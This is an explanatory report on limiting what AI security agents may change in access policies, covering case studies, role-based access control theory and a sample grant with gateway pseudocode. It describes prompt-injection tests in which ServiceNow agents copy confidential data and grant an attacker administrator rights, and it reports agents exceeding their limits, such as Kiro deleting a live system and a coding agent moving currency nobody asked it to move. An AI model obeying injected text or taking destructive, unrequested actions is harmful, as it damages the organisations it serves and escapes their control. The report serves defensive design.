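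When the administrator had the ticket-reading agent work on this ticket, that agent enlisted the record-editing agent, which copied text from a confidential ticket into the ordinary user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other trials, Costello got an agent to assign the administrator role to the malicious user. This is about as serious as a change to access can be, because it changes who has authority over the system rather than only leaking information.

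Now Assist agents run by default with the rights of whoever starts the interaction, in this case the administrator. The agents therefore did only what the administrator could have done, but the administrator had not written the ticket. A stricter check would also require the text's author to have the right to make the change, so *c* would have to lie in all of *R*(agent), *R*(user) and *R*(author). Applying this check to everything an agent reads would make a security agent useless. For example, the owner of a computer that scans the freight company's ports has no rights over the company's firewall, so the agent could never block that computer after reading about it in a log.

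The agent needs to treat the log as evidence, not as permission. OpenAI's principle is that companies should prevent untrusted content from authorizing consequential actions by itself. In the port-scan case, the log is evidence that an address has tried hundreds of ports, and a rule the company wrote beforehand authorizes the block. A ticket from outside would never authorize admitting an address. The company can't rely on the language model to distinguish evidence from permission, because the attack succeeds by making the model confuse them. OpenAI therefore wants authorization controls to keep working when the agent is mistaken, which implies that something other than the agent has to apply them.

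Costello gives no success rates, so the experiment shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The attacks succeed only where agents are set up to run tools without a person reviewing each action, and Costello recommends supervision for any tool that edits records or sends email. ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. AppOmni sells a monitoring product that Costello built, and the write-up advertises it.

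Even so, the setting closely resembles a security team's work. Costello considers an agent particularly susceptible if its task involves reading a field that someone other than its user filled in. Almost every agent that handles alerts reads such fields.

### Rights the owners did not mean to give

Companies can also give an agent too much access without noticing. Kayne McGladrey, who advises businesses on identity risk, told VentureBeat that organizations copy human user accounts for their agents. The agent then gets every right the person has collected over the years, whether or not it needs them. An agent may also gain rights later by inheriting a role. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list this as one way agents end up with more access than they should have. If the freight company adds its agent to the on-call group so that it receives alerts, and on-call staff may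 edit the blocklist, the agent can edit the blocklist too.

In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, and can change contracts and approve payments. Other systems check permissions only at start-up, so an agent may keep using a right after the company has withdrawn it.

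Default settings can have the same effect. In Now Assist, agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel join one team and can discover each other by default. Costello's ticket-reading agent looked harmless on its own, but it could draw on everything the record-editing agent could do. A reviewer who checked each agent's tools separately would have missed this. Now Assist also has a setting, off by default, that makes an agent run all of its tools without supervision as soon as one of them may do so. Whoever switches it on may be thinking of only one tool.

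The most disputed case involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AI tools had contributed to outages at Amazon's cloud business the year before. In one outage, according to Halamish and Tokarev's summary of the report, Kiro was troubleshooting and decided to "delete and recreate" part of a live system. The service that customers use to analyse their cloud costs was down for about 13 hours. Amazon replied that access settings, not the AI tool, were at fault.

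These explanations are compatible. Access settings made the deletion possible, and the agent chose it from among the things it was able to do. An engineer with the same settings could have deleted the same system, so Amazon is right that correcting them would remove the danger. It does not follow that the agent's choice was irrelevant, because settings that are too broad can go unnoticed for years if the people who hold the rights never think of using them in that way. (Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, and misconfigured access is an easier fault to admit than an unreliable product.)

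Kiro did not change a security policy, but rebuilding from scratch is also a tempting way to repair a firewall's rules. The damage there could be harder to notice than an outage, which at least gets reported. If the freight company's agent deleted a faulty rule set and recreated it from a standard template, most traffic would flow as before. But the new rules would lack the exception somebody once added by hand for the customs broker, and any block staff had added after an earlier attack.

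The other well-known example is an internal security test at ServiceNow in 2025, which Cross (2026) describes in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*. Testers used prompt injection to get an AI agent for routine personnel requests to change employees' salaries. The agent's account included a function for writing to the salary database. Its owners did not intend the agent to use this function, but no control blocked the attempt. Cross's account is second-hand, based on an interview that Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, gave to *Analytics India Magazine*. It is also somewhat careless, because Cross writes in the summary that the agent had only read access to salaries, which would have made the test fail.

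A salary is a record, not a rule, so this incident didn't involve a change to security policy either. But it shows that a tool may be able to do more than it is meant to do. The personnel agent's owners considered only the functions they intended it to use, although its account gave it access to others. A company could easily make the same mistake with a firewall connector. If it lists the connector as "the blocking tool", it may never check what else the connector's key permits.

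Cross concludes that the test exposed a gap in permissions, not a failure of the model. This conclusion, which is much like Amazon's position, is only partly convincing, because the result depended on both a writable database and a model that obeyed the wrong person. Still, permissions are more useful to focus on for someone deciding what to allow an agent today, because a company can quickly remove a function from an account but cannot make a language model immune to persuasion.

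### What incident collections count

Single cases do not show how often agents change rules they should have left alone. Halamish and Tokarev assembled the largest collection discussed here. They gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, safety research, the security press and developers' online discussions. They sorted the reports with the language model Claude, reviewed the results by hand, and arrived at 344 verified cases in which an AI system harmed an organization. The figure Cyera promotes most, 188, counts a subset of these cases.

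It is not entirely clear what the 188 have in common. At one point Halamish and Tokarev define them as cases of direct harm without an outside attacker, and at another as cases that involved companies' live systems. Their categories fit neither total:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed guardrails and escalated privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 |
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
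| Disrupted services | 30 |
| Silently corrupted results | 23 |
| Financial harm | 19 |
| Sum | 218 |

They do not explain the difference. There may also be some double counting, since three supposedly separate cases each involve an agent stuck in a loop and a bill of exactly $47,000. That could be a coincidence or one story that different people retold.

The collection has no separate category for changed permissions and rules. Such cases would presumably fall among the 59 in the first row, which make up between 17% and 31% of the collection, depending on the total used. That share probably far overstates how often agents changed permissions or rules, because the row also includes agents that had no limits and agents that borrowed a developer's rights. Halamish and Tokarev discuss three examples from the row. In one, a coding agent moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between a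 user's accounts when the user had asked it only to close a trading position. In another, an agent created a new cloud project with a billing arrangement that nobody had requested. In the third, a coding agent went beyond what its user had approved, but they give no further detail. They don't describe an agent rewriting an access rule in any of the three.

All three examples come from the public page where users report problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Programmers who lose work to a coding agent often complain in public, while a security team whose agent opened a port by mistake would normally record this in a private ticket and have good reasons to keep it there. Failures by coding agents are therefore much more likely to enter the collection than failures by firewall agents, regardless of which fail more often. The entries can also be one-sided. For example, Halamish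 and Tokarev describe the Kiro outage without including Amazon's reply.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More agents could produce more incidents even if each agent had become safer, and nobody knows how many agents were running. Another Cyera analysis, *The Helpful Agent Problem*, uses a random sample of 500. Random sampling prevents researchers from picking the most striking cases, but it misses incidents that aren't in the records they sample from.

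Confidential surveys avoid some of this. The Paypers reports on a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, commissioned by Token Security. Among organizations that had experienced an incident with an AI agent, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disrupted operations and 35% financial losses. But each of these harms could have come from a changed rule or from something else.

Halamish and Tokarev suspect that cases involving permissions go largely unreported, because a company that finds an unwanted change can quietly reverse it. Other companies may never notice such a change. A rule that admits one address too many interrupts no service and does no harm until someone uses it, and the company may then record the event as a break-in and never trace it to the agent.

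## Why small rights to change policy can add up

The ticket-reading agent in Aaron Costello's test could not edit records, but it could enlist another agent that could. Rights to change policy can combine similarly, even without an attack. If one program may add people to a group and another may promote that group's members, the two can give someone access that neither could give alone. Computer scientists have studied such combinations since the 1970s and found that it can be very hard to tell what a set of administrative rights ultimately allows.

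### The access matrix

Much of this work starts from the *access matrix*, a table that Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, used to describe who may do what. Each row stands for a *subject*, such as a person or a program, and each column for an *object*, which is anything the system protects. The cell where they meet lists the subject's *rights* to the object. Part of the freight company's matrix might look like this:

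| | Payroll application | Incident log |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | owner | owner |
| Payroll clerk | open | |
| AI agent | | read* |

Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. A subject with the owner right to an object can add any right to that object to anyone's cell, so the administrator could let the clerk read the incident log. The asterisk marks a *copy flag*, which allows a subject to pass a right on, so the agent could also let the clerk read the log without owning it. Lampson made the flag optional because otherwise nobody could stop an "undebugged" subordinate program from giving access away.

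Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a formal model in which every change goes through a *command*. A command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. Only six operations exist: entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. A command for sharing a file could read:

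*share*(*s*, *t*, *o*): if "owner" is in cell (*s*, *o*), enter "read" into cell (*t*, *o*).

The *safety question* is whether some sequence of permitted commands can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it before. If so, the right can leak. Ordinary sharing also counts as a leak, but it is harmless if the owner intends it. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix first, so that the answer shows whether the remaining subjects could spread the right on their own.

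### Why no algorithm answers the question for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every possible system. They did so by showing that a set of commands can imitate any *Turing machine*. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

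In the proof, each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject. The symbol written in the cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The subject at the head's position also has a right that stands for the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old symbol and state with the new ones. If the head moves past the last subject, the command creates another. The right that stands for the final state then appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could answer every safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible.

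The proof doesn't prevent a company from showing that its own system is safe. It rules out a general method, and Harrison and colleagues wrote that it should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because they can study individual or restricted cases. Several restrictions make the question decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers it correctly:

- If no command can create subjects or objects, the matrix has only finitely many possible contents, and a computer could in principle try them all.
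- If every command performs a single operation, an algorithm exists, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.
- Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a particular system in 1976 for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to the textbook chapter O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*.

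In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in the proof about single-operation commands, but the main result still holds. They also noticed that the formal definition counts a right as leaked if someone removes it and then puts it back in the same cell. The safety question remains undecidable even if such restored rights don't count as leaks.

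Every real company has a finite number of accounts and files, so an algorithm could in principle answer the question for it, but this might take too long to be practical.

### Rules for assigning roles

A matrix with a row for each of the freight company's 900 employees would be tedious to maintain. Many organizations instead attach rights to *roles*, such as payroll clerk, and assign people to roles. In *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999) proposed also using roles to determine who may make these assignments. Their definition of a user already included "an autonomous agent" as well as a human being.

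Their central rule, *can_assign*(*x*, *y*, *Z*), allows a member of the administrative role *x* to assign a user to any role in the set *Z* if the user's current roles satisfy the *precondition* *y*. The precondition can combine roles with "and", "or" and "not". A separate rule, *can_revoke*, specifies who may remove users from which roles, and it has no precondition.

The set *Z* can be written as a *role range*. Roles often form a hierarchy in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones, and a range covers the roles between two roles in that hierarchy. A square bracket includes the endpoint and a round bracket excludes it. In an example from Sandhu and colleagues, a project's security officer may assign members of the engineering department to any role in the range [engineer, project lead). The range includes the project's production and quality engineers but not its lead.

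The department's security officer has a wider range, from just above the basic department role to just below the director. If the department adds a third project, its roles fall inside this range without anyone editing the rule. This is convenient, but an agent with such a range would also gain authority whenever someone added a role to that part of the hierarchy. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the hierarchy could make a range "drastically different from its original meaning". Li and Mao, in *Administration in Role-Based Access Control*, add that roles usually follow job functions while an administrator's area of responsibility follows the organization chart. A range may therefore not match any department that an administrator runs.

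### A chain of two assignments

Suppose the freight company has the roles employee, responder and network administrator. Responders receive security alerts, and network administrators may change the firewall's rules. The AI agent may make any employee a responder, so that it can call in whoever knows the affected machine. A second automated system manages the on-call rota and may make any responder a network administrator, so that someone can repair the firewall at night. Two rules express this:

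1. *can_assign*(AI agent, employee, {responder})
2. *can_assign*(rota system, responder, {network administrator})

Each rule is reasonable by itself, and the agent's rule doesn't mention network administrators at all. Now take a warehouse clerk whose only role is employee. The states that the clerk can reach depend on which rules are in force:

| Rules in force | Sets of roles the clerk can reach |
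|---|---|
| Only the agent's rule | {employee}; {employee, responder} |
| Only the rota system's rule | {employee} |
| Both rules | {employee}; {employee, responder}; {employee, responder, network administrator} |

If the rota system promotes every new responder automatically, the agent can in effect create a network administrator with one assignment. If the agent's own account also has the employee role, the agent could start the chain for itself.

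Undoing the agent's step afterwards would not be enough. A precondition applies only when a role is assigned, so a clerk who is later removed from the responders remains a network administrator. This adds a fourth reachable state, {employee, network administrator}, which contains no record of how the clerk became an administrator.

The company could break the chain with a stricter precondition on the rota system's rule. The rule could require "responder and certified engineer", and only the personnel manager could assign the certified engineer role. The clerk could then become a responder but go no further. The agent could still start the chain for someone who is already certified, but the personnel manager has vetted those people. This works only if no program can assign the certified engineer role. If the agent's rule used a role range and someone placed the new role inside it, the agent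 could assign that role too.

A precondition that requires the absence of a role is easier to get around. *MOHAWK* (Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues, 2013) gives a sample policy in which an administrator may assign an accountant to the finance role only if the accountant is not an auditor. Bob is both an accountant and an auditor, so the administrator cannot assign him to finance directly. But the same administrator may also remove people from the audit role and add anyone to it, and so can remove Bob from audit, assign him to finance and make him an auditor again. Every step satisfies its rule, and Bob ends up with both roles. To prevent this, the company would need a constraint that forbids holding both roles at once, a form of separation of duties.

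### Checking a right before granting it

*Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, by Li and Tripunitara, describes a systematic way to find such chains. The method needs the current state (who has which roles), the rules for changing it, and a query such as "is the clerk a network administrator?" The query is *possible* if the answer is yes in at least one state reachable under those rules, and *necessary* if the answer is yes in all of them.

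This covers more than leaks. The company could ask whether the payroll clerk will always be able to open payroll. If not, someone could lock the clerk out, which matters if an agent is allowed to remove people from roles. The company could also ask whether only employees will ever be able to enter the office.

The analysis can also include a set of *trusted users*, who have the authority to bring about a bad state but whom the company trusts not to. In one of Li and Tripunitara's examples, Alice is a part-time engineer, and a manager may make her a project lead only if she works full time. Only Carol in human resources can change Alice's status to full time. If Carol is trusted, the analyst assumes that she makes no assignments, so Alice cannot become a project lead. If nobody is trusted, Alice can become one, because Carol might make her full time.

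If the freight company trusted the rota system, its analysis would miss the chain and wrongly show the clerk getting no further than the responder role. The rota system exists to promote responders and will do so. The company should trust an account in this sense only if whoever controls it checks the consequences of a change before making it.

Li and Tripunitara want trusted administrators to run this check routinely. Before granting an administrative right, an administrator would add it to a copy of the rules, rerun the analysis and go ahead only if the required properties still held. The freight company would then have discovered the chain before it had given both programs their rights.

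### How hard the analysis is

For two simple classes of rules whose preconditions cannot use "not", Li and Tripunitara found efficient algorithms for answering queries about a fixed list of users. Their running time is polynomial in the size of the policy. Checking whether the members of one role will always belong to another is harder (coNP-complete), so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

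Allowing "not" in a rule's conditions makes even simple queries hard to answer. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues studied the ARBAC97 rules for assigning users and asked only whether a given user can ever join a given role. This question is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can answer it with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the policy. Some restricted versions are NP-complete, which is still hard. Two others can be solved in polynomial time, and one of these covers the scheme built into Oracle's database software.

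In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues also proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete and connected it to planning in artificial intelligence, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. An AI agent looking for a way around a refusal searches in much the same way, so it might find a chain of policy changes that its owners missed.

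The difficulty comes from the number of possible states. With 20 roles, one employee can have any of 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. For 900 employees, there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 5,419 digits.

An analysis rarely has to track every user at once. If the same people always hold the roles that may assign other roles, it can track one user at a time, because each precondition depends only on the roles of the person receiving the assignment. This holds for the freight company as long as network administrators may edit the firewall but not assign roles. If they may also assign roles, a promoted clerk can promote others, and the analysis has to track several people at once.

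Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato proved in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that following *k* + 1 users is always enough in this case, where *k* is the number of roles that carry the right to assign roles. These users are the person who reaches the target role and at most one helper for each of the *k* roles. If the agent, the rota system and the network administrators had separate roles, the freight company would have to follow four users instead of 900. Four users and 20 roles still allow about 10²⁴ combinations of role assignments, so practical tools simplify the policy before they search.

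### What tools have managed in practice

Two tools from the same researchers show what was feasible on ordinary computers in the early 2010s. *Security Analysis of Role-based Access Control through Program Verification*, by Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, introduced the earlier tool, VAC, which turns a policy into a computer program and applies methods for finding software errors. VAC follows only some combinations of roles and deliberately overestimates what users can reach. The later tool removes roles and rules that cannot affect the answer, such as a rule that permits only what a less strict rule already permits.

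| Tool | Policy | Roles | Rules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAC | Hospital | 12 | 24 | 0.3 seconds |
| VAC | University | 32 | 132 | Under 1 second |
| VAC | Bank with four branches | 136 | 2,372 | About 13 minutes |
| Simplifying tool | Hospital with 1,092 users | 12 | 25 | Up to 0.3 seconds |
| Simplifying tool | Constructed test policies | 40,000 | 200,000 | 15 to 21 minutes |

The times measure different things because VAC completed the proof in the cases listed, while the simplifying tool prepared a policy for another program to check. That program then needed only a few seconds for the simplified hospital and university policies, whereas several other programs never finished on the original policies.

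Simplification also worked much better for some policies than for others. It reduced the largest test policies to a single role and a single rule, but it left more than 460 roles and 3,200 rules for two queries about a bank with 612 roles and 6,142 rules.

VAC overestimates which roles users can obtain, so it can prove that a role is out of reach but cannot confirm that someone could obtain it. MOHAWK, built by Jayaraman and colleagues, is more useful for finding and repairing a chain. It first leaves out roles that seem irrelevant, then restores them in stages if it finds no error. When it finds one, it prints the sequence of actions that leads to it, so an administrator can see which rule to tighten.

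The freight company has fewer users than the hospital and would probably need only a few dozen roles, so writing down an accurate set of rules is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

### What the model leaves out

Li and Tripunitara require the rules in the analysis to include every change an untrusted user could make. At the freight company, rights come from several places. The login service assigns roles, but playbooks can also change group memberships, and the rota system may belong to a different product. The personnel database determines who counts as an employee, so anyone who can add a record to it can start the chain one step earlier. Someone who analyzed only the agent's permissions in the login service would wrongly conclude that the clerk cannot become a network administrator.

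Effects outside the table of roles can matter too. Li and Mao describe a weakness that Oracle's database software had in 2007. A user with permission to create roles could create many of them and grant them to PUBLIC, a role that everyone has. Because Oracle limited how many roles could be active at once, other users could no longer log in. In an analysis of who may obtain which role, the new roles would have seemed harmless unless the model also included the limit.

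AI agents make it harder to write a complete model. A table of roles would not have shown that Costello's ticket-reading agent could enlist another agent. An agent might also persuade a human administrator to make an assignment, and an analysis that treated the administrator as trusted would miss this.

When a company is unsure whether a program can grant a right, it should assume in its model that the program can. An extra rule can only add reachable states, so at worst it causes a false alarm, but a missing rule can hide a real chain of policy changes. For the same reason, it makes sense to model everything an agent's account permits rather than only the tasks its owners intend.

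### Possible and likely chains

Even a complete model shows only which chains of changes are possible. It treats a chain that the rota system completes every evening the same as one that requires five managers to make unusual decisions in the right order. A large company could receive more warnings than it can deal with, most of them about events that will never happen. To decide which to deal with first, it would have to estimate separately how likely each chain is and how much damage it could do.

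However, such estimates are least reliable for AI agents. Harrison and colleagues left the order of commands open in their model because changes to privileges in real systems "occur in an unpredictable order". This clearly applies to an agent that chooses its own steps. A thousand uneventful nights show how the agent handles ordinary alerts, but not how it responds when someone plants text in a log to trigger an unusual action. Worst-case analysis doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will choose, so its conclusions hold even if the agent is mistaken or manipulated.

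Long chains are also more plausible when programs make the assignments. Among people, a chain through several administrators usually requires a conspiracy or a series of mistakes. Ferrara and colleagues noted in their work on the simplifying tool that when the administrators are programs, an attacker may need only to exploit the software. If the agent wrongly makes a clerk a responder, the rota system can then promote the clerk without any collusion.

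A warning from worst-case analysis need not force the company to give up a useful right, because removing one link is enough to break a chain. The stricter precondition on the rota system's rule does this while still letting the agent call in responders. The company can also accept a chain whose worst outcome is tolerable. If responders could only read alerts, and no other rule allowed further changes based on that role, an agent that appointed the wrong responder would do little damage, even if it did so repeatedly.

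## Setting limits on what an agent may change

A stricter precondition can break a chain of role assignments, but the freight company's agent mostly edits lists, so those edits need limits too. A limit holds only if something other than the agent checks each edit against it before the edit takes effect. OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it restricts. Advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews requests, should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

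### Objects, direction, size, duration and rate

A limit on objects names the lists, rules and groups that the agent may edit. The firewall or login service can often enforce this limit through the role assigned to the agent's account, although the available roles may be too coarse. The limit fails when someone uses an object for a new purpose. Suppose the agent may edit a list called agent-blocks, and an administrator later uses that list in a rule that allows traffic. The agent can then let traffic through by editing the list, even though its permissions have not changed.

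A limit on direction lets through changes that tighten access and holds back changes that loosen it. The management interface, or a program in front of it, has to check whether a change would allow any request that the current policy refuses. This is easy for a blocklist, where adding an entry tightens access and removing one loosens it. In an ordered rule set, the effect of one rule depends on the rules above it, so the software has to compare the old and new versions of the whole set. Even a perfect comparison misses some changes. For example, adding an address to the never-block list doesn't change current access, but it prevents the agent from blocking that address later.

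The size of a change is easy to check for addresses, because an entry ending in /*n* covers 2³²⁻ⁿ addresses. A program that accepts list entries can allow /24 (256 addresses) and reject /23 (512). For groups, the program should count people instead of edits, since adding one group to another is a single edit that may bring in hundreds of members. An agent can get around a size limit by splitting a large change into small ones. The limit also treats an address used by a whole organization the same as any other.

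A time limit on an agent's changes needs a timer outside the agent to remove each change when it expires, because ending the agent's session does not remove them. AWS's *Understanding permissions*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, describes separate limits for a temporary session and for any roles that someone creates or manages through it. If the timer stops, every temporary block becomes permanent, and an agent allowed to renew its own blocks can keep one in place indefinitely.

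A rate limit counts recent changes and stops the agent when the count reaches a maximum. Its effect depends on which agents and tasks share a counter. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that two agents with permission to make one purchase each will make two. Similarly, if each new task starts with a fresh allowance of *B* changes, someone who splits a job into *n* tasks can make *nB* changes. The counter also has to check the total and record the new change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, under a limit of ten, two copies of an agent could both read a count of nine and each make another change. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

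Together, these limits cap the number of addresses the agent can block at once. If each entry covers at most *s* addresses and lasts *d* hours, where *d* is a whole number, and the agent may add *r* entries in any 60 minutes, the maximum is *s* × *r* × *d*. With 256 addresses, ten entries and a one-hour expiry, the maximum is 2,560. With a one-day expiry, it is 61,440. If the entry counter instead reset on the hour, the agent could exceed 2,560 by adding ten entries at 2:59 and ten more at 3:00.

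### Ceilings in AWS, Kubernetes and Azure

Cloud platforms have long faced a similar problem with human administrators, who need to give other people access without being able to grant unlimited access. AWS lets an administrator attach a *permissions boundary* to a user. The boundary grants no permissions by itself, and the user can do only what both the boundary and their ordinary permissions allow.

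In the example in AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an administrator named María wants Zhang to create user accounts. She writes one boundary for the new users and another for Zhang, which lets him create a user only if he attaches the first boundary. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses his request. He then attaches it and creates a user named Nikhil, whom he gives a policy that grants full control over access management. Nikhil still can't create users or edit his own policies, because his boundary doesn't allow either action.

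María also protects the boundaries themselves. Zhang can't edit or delete either one, and he can't remove a boundary from any user, including himself. But this arrangement leaves some gaps:

- Zhang can create a user who reads stored files that he cannot read himself. AWS notes that María is in effect trusting him with those files.
- He can reset the password of any user except María. If the company had a second administrator without a boundary, Zhang could log in as that person unless María protected that account too.
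- A policy attached to a resource can give a user access that the boundary merely fails to mention. Nikhil could read a stored password this way. He could not read the company's logs, because his boundary explicitly denies access to them.

A company should explicitly deny any action an agent must never take, as well as leaving it off the list of permitted actions.

A company with many AWS accounts can set maximum permissions across them. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that these policies restrict every user in a member account, even the root user, who otherwise has complete control of that account. They do not restrict the management account, from which the company runs the organization, so they would not limit an agent working there. They also do not restrict outsiders to whom a resource's own policy gives access. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* describes a way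 to set maximum permissions on the resources themselves, but this also excludes resources in the management account.

An account that leaves an organization is no longer subject to the organization's limits on permissions. In a new service for a limited number of customers, AWS applies a control policy that users cannot change. One of its statements, BlockOrgEscape, denies actions such as closing the account.

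Kubernetes, which runs applications across a cluster of machines, normally prevents administrators from granting permissions they don't have themselves. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, someone can create or edit a role only if they already have every permission in it or have the *escalate* permission. To assign a role, they need either all of its permissions or the *bind* permission for that role. The programming interface enforces both rules, so they apply even if the cluster uses a different system for its other access decisions.

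This ceiling is simple but suits a security agent badly, because an agent that assigns access would need to have that access itself. OASIS separates the right to assign access from the right to use it. The bind permission also lets an agent assign roles it does not have. In an example from the documentation, user-1 may assign only the roles admin, edit and view, and only within one section of the cluster. Leaving out the list of names would let user-1 assign any cluster-wide role there. Neither check depends on who receives the role, so user-1 could also assign itself the admin role.

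Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, supports conditions that limit which roles a person can assign and who can receive them. In Microsoft's *Delegate Azure access management to others*, an administrator named Alice lets Dara assign only two backup roles, and only to the Marketing and Sales groups. If Dara tries to assign another role or choose another recipient, the request fails. Without these conditions, Dara could assign any role to anyone, including Dara. One reason Microsoft gives for using conditions is that they let an automated service account manage access without full permissions.

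The condition applies only to the assignment it is attached to, so Microsoft tells administrators to add it to every assignment that lets the delegate create or delete role assignments. If Dara also held an older assignment of this kind without the condition, the new restriction would have no effect.

### The rule against self-amendment

All of these limits depend on the rule that an agent should not be able to edit its own permissions, the approval requirements that apply to it, or the limits above it.

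*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) extends this rule to decisions about evidence. If a company gives an agent more authority for passing certain tests, the agent should not be able to decide which tests count.

Let *W* be everything the agent can change, directly or through others, and let *L* be everything that determines what the agent may do. The rule is that *W* and *L* must have nothing in common. It is easy to put the agent's own permissions in *L* and forget the rest:

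- *Groups.* An agent that may edit a group can add itself. Azure's condition doesn't prevent this, because anyone who can add a person to the Marketing group can give that person its backup role without making a role assignment.
- *Templates.* If the company creates service accounts from a template, an agent that edits the template can give extra permissions to the next account. If the company rebuilds the agent's own account from it after each update, the agent will receive them too.
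- *Other agents.* An agent that can rewrite a more powerful agent's instructions or list of tools can use that agent's rights.
- *Credentials.* Kubernetes excludes stored secrets from its general read-only role, because they include service accounts' credentials. An agent that can read them can act as any of those accounts in its section of the cluster.
- *Approvers.* An agent that can create accounts might create one to approve its requests. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, call this self-certification. They would judge whether an approver is independent by who controls it, not by its name.

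An agent can sometimes bypass a policy without gaining new permissions. In older Kubernetes clusters, two standard roles included permission to edit the records that determine where a load balancer sends traffic. Someone with either role could use these records to expose an internal service that a network policy was supposed to isolate. Kubernetes removed this permission from the standard roles in clusters created with version 1.22 or later, but older clusters keep it after an upgrade.

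To find the members of *L*, a company can start with the checks that restrict the agent and list what each one reads. It then asks which people or programs can edit those things and what determines their rights, and repeats these questions until it reaches accounts that the agent cannot influence. This is the same kind of search as the analysis of role assignments, done in reverse, and it misses the same things.

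### Whether tightening is safe to automate

A convenient rule would let the agent tighten access freely but require a person to approve every change that loosens it. There is a good argument for this rule, because access opened by mistake is harder to notice than access blocked by mistake, and nobody can take back data that an intruder has copied.

But tightening security rules can also do serious harm. Suppose a hospital's response agent notices unusual traffic from the server that sends laboratory results to the wards, and blocks that traffic. A policy that lets the agent remove access but not grant it would allow the block. Doctors would then treat patients without the results, and lifting the block an hour later would not undo the decisions they had made.

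The agent could also block the people who would correct its mistake. If the security team works from home at night and the agent blocks the team's remote connection, nobody on the team can log in to remove the block. An expiry time helps if the block expires without anyone logging in. A block can also help an intruder. If the agent cuts the log platform off from the firewall, the company stops seeing attacks.

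These cases are hypothetical, but platform documentation reflects similar concerns. AWS strongly recommends testing a control policy on one account, or a few at a time, to avoid locking users out of important services. If an administrator removes the default allow-all policy without replacing it, every action in the member accounts fails. In one arrangement Microsoft describes, a user named Dara may assign only two roles but may remove any role assignment. Dara could therefore take away other administrators' access, even though the arrangement treats removal as harmless.

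Some changes that loosen security rules are fairly safe. If the agent removes a block it added ten minutes earlier, it restores the access that existed before. An outsider who tricked the agent into doing this would usually be no better off than if the agent had never added the block, unless staff had seen the block and so decided not to add their own.

Wei and Xiong propose sorting effects by whether anyone can reverse them. Under their scheme, an agent may have standing authority to read data and make reversible changes, but it needs fresh human approval for disclosures, physical actions and other irreversible effects. Reversibility is a better test than the direction of a change, but applying it requires examining the consequences of a policy change as well as the change itself. A blocklist entry can always be removed, but the consequences of blocking a laboratory server may be irreversible.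 Whether the agent may block an address should therefore also depend on who needs that address.

### A sample grant

The freight company could write its response agent's grant as follows:

1. The agent may use this grant while it works on an open alert, for at most four hours.
2. It may add entries to the list agent-blocks. One firewall rule uses this list to refuse connections, and no other rule may use it.
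3. An entry may cover at most 256 addresses and none from the never-block list.
4. Each entry ends after one hour. The agent may remove an entry sooner if it added that entry itself.
5. All copies of the agent together may add at most ten entries in any 60 minutes.
6. If a new entry would exceed the limits on size or rate, or would include a never-block address, the on-call engineer decides.
7. The agent may change nothing else, including this grant, the never-block list and the choice of on-call engineer.

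A small program, the gateway, applies the grant and holds the only key to the list. The agent has no key of its own, because it could use one to avoid the gateway. In the pseudocode below, the first line that gives a decision ends the check:

```
decide(request):
  if request.account is not "response-agent":      refuse
  if alert is closed or grant is over 4 hours old: refuse
  if request.object is not "agent-blocks":         refuse
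  if request.action is "remove":
      if the agent added this entry:               allow
      else:                                        refuse
  if request.action is not "add":                  refuse
  if size(request.entry) > 256:                    escalate
  if request.entry overlaps never_block:           escalate
  if not reserve_place(10 per 60 minutes):         escalate
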